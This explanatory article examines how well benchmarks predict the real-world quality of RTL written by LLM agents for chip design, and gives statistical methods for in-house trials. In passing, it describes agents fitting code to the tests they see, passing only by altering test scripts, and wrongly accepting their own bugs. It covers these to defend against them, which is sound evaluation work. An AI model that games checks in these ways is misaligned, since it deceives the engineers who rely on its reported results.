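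Krishna and colleagues describe the checks for all four designs in their paper, which makes it possible to judge them:

| Design | Reference for correct results | Amount of testing |
|---|---|---|
| VerTQ | Python programs and data captured from a language model | All 36 layers of the model, with a context of 64 tokens |
| AES encryption core | A Python cryptography library | Published test cases and about 100,000 random inputs |
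| Floating-point adder | Python's numerical library | 918,000 inputs |
| Network switch that adds data in transit | Testbenches that the agent wrote | About 23,000 packets |

The references for the first three are independent of the agent, which is much better than having it invent the expected values. The number of tests is less reassuring. If a fault in the adder affected one pair of inputs in a million, 918,000 random tests would miss it 40% of the time, although the agent also chose corner cases deliberately. VerTQ's short context is a bigger gap. AIChipBench found that errors in stored data can take many steps to reach the output, and Krishna and colleagues say that a test with 32,000 tokens would need an emulator or a server farm.

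VerTQ's arithmetic is less precise than the Python reference in places, so small mismatches were normal, and the agent had to decide which came from acceptable reductions in precision and which from bugs. It found a real bug in a unit that calculates exponentials. But an agent that judges its own mismatches can wrongly accept a bug, and the paper reports no outside audit of those decisions.

#### Processors that ran on hardware

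*LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026) describes agents that extended a basic RISC-V core. The researchers ran some of the designs on an FPGA board, a check that VerCore lacked when Verkor announced it, and the measurements helped the agents decide what to do next. People had a larger role than in Verkor's account. They set the goals, suggested directions such as executing several instructions at once, approved the work and decided when to stop.

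The log for the worker agents has 115 RTL simulations, 40 FPGA implementations and 4 runs on the board. Most benchmark scores come from RTL simulation. It takes a long time to reach a board run, but an FPGA at 100 MHz runs ChiProgramBench's 37 million test cycles in under half a second, so it can expose errors that take billions of cycles to appear.

### NVIDIA's account of its own engineering

NVIDIA builds benchmarks, sells the computers that run design tools, and designs chips with them, so it could in principle publish what others lack, a study of whether benchmark scores predict results in real projects. In *Nvidia Accelerates Chip Engineering With AI Agents*, Burt (2026) reports that Tim Costa, who runs computational engineering at the company, told journalists in July that AI was moving from a productivity aid to basic engineering infrastructure. Costa said models let engineers compare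 many more design alternatives, while the existing physics and design-rule checks stay in place and run more often.

The only measurement in Burt's account is of hardware speed. NVIDIA runs simulation, formal verification and layout tools for its future chips on its own Vera processor, and says that in early tests two such tools ran 1.5 times as fast as on a competing AMD processor. Faster checks are useful and might reduce escapes by letting engineers run more tests in the same time, but the speed tests did not measure how often an agent's RTL is right. Costa did not say how many agent-written changes were accepted, how many defects were found in them, or how many hours of review they saved.

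NVIDIA reports high CVDP scores for ACE-RTL but no matching figures from its own projects. The study of 12 internal debugging tasks is the most useful public evidence from inside NVIDIA because it counted wrong diagnoses as well as right ones, although it had a different purpose.

### Which respins a benchmark could foresee

Even a perfect predictor of RTL quality would predict only some of what happens to a chip. Companies manufacture a chip again for many reasons, and the suites test them unevenly:

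| Error that can force a respin | Suites that come closest | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong logic inside a block | CVDP, RealBench, ChipBench | Rare states; CVDP's harnesses let a quarter of planted faults through |
| Blocks that don't fit together | HWE-Bench, RTL-BenchLS projects | Whole chips running their real software |
| A misread, unclear or changing specification | SpecRead | Talking to the people who wrote it; CVDP removed unclear prompts |
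| Paths that are too slow or too fast | CLOSER-Bench, IC-Atlas | In CLOSER-Bench, recent manufacturing processes |
| Signals that pass between parts with different clocks | Some design exercises | Random timing effects, which ordinary simulation doesn't model |
| Voltage that sags when many gates switch | – | Absent from CLOSER-Bench's seven checks |
| Analog circuits that miss their targets | IC-Atlas, SGAnalog | Variety; IC-Atlas has nine analog tasks |

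A count of manufacturing rounds, like the one in Siemens' industry survey, combines the effects of errors from every row of the table. Suppose half of all respins came from wrong logic and a better model prevented a fifth of those. Respins would fall by only a tenth, which a company making a few chips a year would not notice. The effect would be easier to see in the number of bugs that engineers log during verification, which is also when errors in the table's first row cause most of their harm.

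The biggest difference between benchmarks and real chip projects is probably that benchmarks don't test fixing the specification. A benchmark gives the model a finished prompt and checks its output against a fixed answer, so it can't reproduce the conversation in which an engineer discovers that the specification is wrong.

### The disagreement over what scores are good for

In November 2026, 钛媒体's *想用AI造芯片？* asked two practitioners about AI chip design, and they disagreed. One, a researcher at a company that builds large models, expects chip design to follow software, where models gradually took over every task that people could split into steps with a checkable result. He compares its current state to coding a year or two earlier, when models could write long passages but left the hardest 10 to 20% to people. He expects the full change in five to ten years. If he is right, benchmarks are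 useful proxies for real projects, because they are made of those checkable steps.

The other engineer has designed digital chips for nearly ten years. He already uses models for front-end code, small scripts and questions about tools, and says that producing code is the easy part. A chip also has to meet its targets for power, speed and area, and engineers have to be able to test it after manufacture. He rates most of the products that vendors call design agents at the lowest level of automation, and some as little more than a model with command-line access. Demonstrations often rely on open-source tools that companies don't use in production, and nobody sends the resulting designs for manufacture. In his view, a real evaluation is a long process that ends with products in use, unlike an exam that gives full marks for the right answers.

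They agree that models will keep moving into chip design. Like the benchmark builders, they also face the practical problem that much of the relevant knowledge is in engineers' heads and confidential documents. The researcher's only solution so far is to hire experts to supply that knowledge and decide what counts as a good result.

HORIZON's developers defend giving agents feedback from tests because it is close to how engineers debug, but they warn that an agent can fit its code to those tests. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, who also built a benchmark, found that the models' code compiled 76% of the time on specification-to-RTL tasks and passed the testbench 42% of the time. Designs that passed usually synthesized well too, but the researchers suspect this is because only the simplest designs passed, and they call for benchmark suites with several interacting modules.

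The evidence from AMD favours the researcher on changes to existing designs. OpenAI's report, published four days after the interviews, describes private RTL, commercial tools and blocks that went into a chip sent for manufacture. The designer had said that demonstrations lacked all three. But every change had an existing design to match, so the steps could be checked from the start. The evidence does not cover the designer's examples of work with no known answer to check against, which were choosing what a new block should do and noticing that its specification is wrong. He also said that no company would currently put hundreds of millions into a chip that AI designs from beginning to end, and AMD has not done so.

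## How to test a model on your own designs

No published study links benchmark scores to defects in real chip projects, so a team that wants to rely on a model has to run its own trial. The trial should cover one kind of work, such as repairing bus interfaces or writing small control blocks, because results on one kind are weak evidence about another.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a trial of this kind outside chip design. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gave AI models its regular work and graded the results by the standard it expects of its staff. The two leading models averaged 65%. The follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met the standard, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of public benchmarks. The first trial had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The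 Epoch Brief*), which is enough to show that a model falls well short but not enough to rank models with similar scores.

### Choosing the tasks

The best source of test tasks is the team's own history of closed bugs and finished modules that were never public. A team can select bugs the way Cui and colleagues did for HWE-Bench. They kept only accepted fixes linked to a reported issue, then removed changes to documentation, build scripts and tool versions. About one pull request in 70 passed all the filters. At that rate, a team would have to sift through nearly 3,000 changes to get 40 tasks, though a company that links every fix to a bug report should need fewer.

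The 40 tasks stand in for future work. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar ones. To estimate accuracy on the wider population, the team should take every eligible task from a set period or draw tasks at random. If engineers pick the bugs they remember, the sample will contain too many unusual ones. The team can check for this by comparing the sample's bug types and repair times with those in the whole bug tracker.

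A closed bug report often contains the diagnosis as well as the symptom. Cui and colleagues checked for hints such as file paths and suggested fixes. The team testing the model should cut each report back to what people knew when they opened it. If an agent goes straight to the faulty file without searching or simulating, the report probably still contains a hint.

Old modules have the opposite problem, because the designer may have settled details in conversation and never added them to the specification. *SpecLoop* (2026) looks for such gaps with a round trip like the one in RTL-BenchLS. An agent rebuilds the RTL from the specification alone, and a formal tool checks whether the result is equivalent to the original. If it is, the specification was detailed enough. The agent never sees the tool's mismatch reports, because they could reveal the original code. A mismatch does not prove that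 the specification is incomplete, since the agent may have made a mistake.

The team can leave a few ambiguous specifications in the trial and count it as a pass when the model asks a sensible question about them. Public benchmarks rarely do this.

### Fixing the conditions

Before the trial, the team should write down the model version, prompts, tools, time and token limits, and number of attempts per task. *System Evaluation and Red-Teaming* (2026), a chapter of an online Harvard textbook on AI in computer architecture, warns that a hosted model can change while its name stays the same. Rerunning a few early tasks at the end may reveal such a change, although a small shift in results could also be due to chance.

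The team should also decide in advance what counts as a failure. An attempt that times out or crashes has failed, and its cost still belongs in the total. If the log has fewer attempts than the number of tasks times the attempts per task, somebody has left some out, and those are seldom successes.

Engineers need separate tasks for adjusting prompts. With 60 tasks, they might tune on 20 and keep 40 for the final run. Each time they change a prompt after seeing results on the 40, the prompt fits those tasks a little better, so the 40 become a less reliable test. A score that rises on the old tasks but not on newly closed bugs is a sign of this.

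### Building the final tests and measuring them

The agent should get the tests that an engineer would have had at the time. The final tests should run on a machine the agent cannot reach, and the agent should never see their results. After the agent submits, the team copies the design into a clean workspace and confirms that protected files are unchanged, as *AIChipBench* does. A design that passes in the agent's workspace but fails in the clean one may depend on an altered script.

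For a repair, the final tests should include the test that exposed the bug, the project's other tests and some runs with new random seeds. As HWE-Bench requires, the test that exposed the bug should fail on the old code and pass with any correct fix.

The team then plants faults in correct designs and counts how many the final tests reject. If the tests catch 45 of 50, the catch rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%. The team can use the share of wrong designs that pass to correct the pass rate with the false-pass formula given earlier.

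Artificial faults are probably too easy to catch. *RTLReviewBench* compared them with real bugs in the same 42 designs, using 12 language models as reviewers. The models missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 artificial ones. They read the code without running it, but simulation may also miss real bugs more often, since many appear only in rare states. A team testing a model on its own designs can reintroduce real bugs from its tracker into the designs they came from.

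### Recording reviews and escapes

For every attempt, the team should record whether the design passed the final tests, whether a reviewer accepted it, and how long the review took, even if the design was rejected. Where possible, the team should hide from reviewers which model or engineer wrote the code. Including a few known-bad designs in the review queue will show whether reviewers have started to skim.

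Some teams will use a language model for the first review. In *RTLReviewBench*, different models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct modules. GPT-5.4 rejected 29%. At that rate, an engineer who needs half an hour to dismiss each mistaken objection would spend more than 14 hours on every 100 correct modules. Telling GPT-4.1 to trace the logic and give its reasons before its verdict raised its accuracy from 70% to 86%. Taking a majority vote over five answers from the same model did not help.

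Escapes take longer to count, because a module that nobody has yet connected to the rest of the chip has had little chance to fail. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a medical guide, recommends asking how thoroughly and for how long the researchers looked when a trial reports no harms. The team should therefore follow each accepted module to a fixed milestone, such as the end of whole-chip simulation, and count escapes in engineers' modules over the same period.

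Asking for a later change to the design is also a useful test. *System Evaluation and Red-Teaming* suggests changing something like a queue's depth and recording the work required. If going from four entries to eight means rewriting the module, the original was worse than its test score implied.

### What a clean record allows

Suppose a model completes 156 tasks, the number in VerilogEval, without a failure. Its true failure rate could still be about 2%. If the rate is *p* and the tasks are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* tasks is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

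$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* takes it from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley.

| Tasks without a failure | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 156 | 1.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A test set that is too small will often miss rare failures. If a model fails once in 1,000 tries, a set of 313 tests will show no failures 73% of the time, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates for a set of safety tests.

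A team should not budget as if the limit were an estimate of the failure rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that such caution can backfire in later calculations, and that standard neutral assumptions can give different estimates. For 156 tasks without a failure, one common assumption gives an average failure rate of 0.6% and another gives 0.3%. They recommend using whatever else is known, which here could include the failure rate of the model's previous version on similar tasks.

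Small failure rates add up across a chip. If a chip has fifty independent modules, each with a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all fifty are right is 0.99^50, or about 60%. At 98% per module, it is 36%. For a 95% chance that all fifty are right, each module would need a 99.9% chance of being right, and the team would need almost 3,000 tasks without a failure to support that figure.

Checks improve the outcome with much less effort. If modules are right 99% of the time and the team's checks catch 90% of the wrong ones, one module in 1,000 goes through with a defect, and a set of fifty has a 95% chance of having no defects. The trial therefore has to measure the tests as well as the model. The 95% figure assumes that defects are independent, but if the model misunderstands one handshake rule, the same error may appear in ten modules and pass the same weak test each time.

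A team that wants to relax its reviews needs a rule for doing so. *READY or Not* (2026) describes a method for deciding when companies can deploy agents. The method sets the threshold on development cases and freezes it. It then calculates a lower limit for the success rate on held-out cases that the agent handles alone, and sends the rest to people. A chip team's rule might be to skip line-by-line review of small modules that pass every final test. To be 95% confident that at least 90% of such modules are correct, the team would need to inspect 29 and find none wrong, 46 and find one wrong, or 61 and find two wrong.

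### Comparing two models on 40 tasks

Suppose model A passes 28 of 40 tasks and model B passes 24, a lead of 10 points. If the two models had attempted separate sets of 40 tasks, the 95% interval for the difference would run from −11 to +31 points. Both attempted the same tasks, so the team can do better by comparing results task by task, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends:

| | B passes | B fails |
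|---|---|---|
| A passes | 20 | 8 |
| A fails | 4 | 8 |

Only the 12 tasks on which the models differ can separate them. If *b* tasks went only to A and *c* only to B, the difference and its approximate 95% interval are

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With *b* = 8, *c* = 4 and *n* = 40, the interval is −7 to +27 points. Two equally good models would split the 12 tasks on which they disagree at least this unevenly 39% of the time. Chance would be an unlikely explanation only if the split were at least 10 to 2. At this level of disagreement, reliably detecting a true 10-point lead would take about 230 tasks.

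Agents that recover from failures pose the same problem. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) finds that identifying the best of several options 5 to 10 points apart would take hundreds or thousands of runs of each. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such comparisons, re-analysed one public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between models ranked next to each other were not statistically significant.

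Three attempts at each of 40 tasks give less information than one attempt at each of 120 tasks, because a model tends to fail the same tasks again. If attempts at a task have a correlation of 0.6, the 120 attempts carry about as much information on the model's pass rate as single attempts at 55 separate tasks. Repeats do reduce the noise from lucky and unlucky attempts. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), averaging repeated attempts at a set of 164 tasks cuts the standard error of a paired comparison from 4 points to 1 or 2. Repeats cannot make up for a set of tasks that misses an important kind of bug.

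If 40 tasks leave two models level, the team can choose on cost.

### Cost per accepted design

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, divide the cost of one attempt by the chance that it succeeds. A $2 attempt that works 40% of the time therefore costs $5 per success. This assumes independent attempts, and their attempt cost covers tokens and tool charges but not review. A team can avoid both limits by adding up what the whole trial cost:

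$$\text{cost per accepted design} = \frac{\text{model and tool costs} + \text{hourly rate} \times \text{review hours}}{\text{designs accepted}}$$

The top line includes every failed attempt. Here are invented figures for 100 tasks with one attempt each, 1.5 hours per review and engineers at $100 an hour:

| | Cheaper model | Dearer model |
|---|---|---|
| Model and tool cost per attempt | $2 | $20 |
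| Designs that reach review | 70 | 70 |
| Designs accepted | 35 | 60 |
| Cost per accepted design, without review | $6 | $33 |
| Cost per accepted design, with review | $306 | $208 |

The cheaper model looks more than five times as economical only if the team leaves out the cost of reviews. Engineers must also complete the tasks the model doesn't finish. If a module written by an engineer costs $550 including review, the 100 tasks cost $55,000 without a model, about $46,500 with the cheaper model and $34,500 with the more expensive one.

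Bugs that escape the checks can outweigh all of this. ZipCPU's author put the cost of a respin at more than $10 million, so an extra one-in-10,000 chance that a module forces a respin adds $1,000 to its expected cost, more than the gap between the two models. A trial of 40 tasks can't detect a difference that small, so the decision has to depend on how well later checks catch bugs.

### When a proof is enough

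The team doesn't need a pass rate for changes that should leave a design's behaviour alone. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* points out that an equivalence check returns a proof or a counterexample, not a level of confidence. The team can therefore accept such a change once the proof is complete, even if the model is often wrong. The AMD blocks in the previous section were work of this kind.

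*LLM-Assisted Verilog Code Refinement for Efficient RTL Clock Gating* (2026) gives a usable pattern. Its agents save power by stopping the clock to registers that do not need to change. The system keeps an edit only if power falls, area stays within 10% of the original, the design meets timing, and a tool proves that the new RTL matches the original. If an agent fails ten times, the system discards its changes. *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (2026), which turns gates back into readable RTL, similarly keeps the original gates wherever a rewrite fails its proof. Its two final proofs together took a median of 2 seconds and at most 251, but proofs that follow a design's registers over time limit the size of design it can handle.

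Before relying on this set-up, the team should plant a fault in the new RTL and confirm that the proof fails. A person should also read the assumptions about inputs, because they can rule out the case that matters. If the tool proves only the first 20 cycles or runs out of time, the change needs a normal review.

| Change | What a proof can establish | What a person must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-up or clock gating | New RTL behaves like the old | Whether the old RTL was right |
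| A different number of cycles | Results match once aligned | Whether the surrounding logic accepts the new timing |
| Bug fix | Nothing changed outside the faulty case | What should happen in the faulty case |
| New block with a software model | RTL matches the software | Whether the software is right, and any timing it leaves open |
| New block with only a written specification | The stated assertions hold | Whether the assertions express the specification |

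You can split the work on a bug fix between a tool and an engineer. When you widen the queue's two-bit counter, for example, a tool can prove that the old and new queues behave the same as long as fewer than four values are waiting. The engineer then only has to decide what a full queue should do.

New blocks require more work from engineers. *FormalRTL* (2026) checks generated RTL against a software model and uses the counterexamples to repair it, in tasks of more than 1,000 lines. Its multipliers were typically larger and slower than engineers' versions, so correct RTL can still need work. If nobody has written a software model, an engineer should settle the open questions in the specification before the agent starts, because an AI model that writes both the RTL and the assertions can misread the specification the same way in both.
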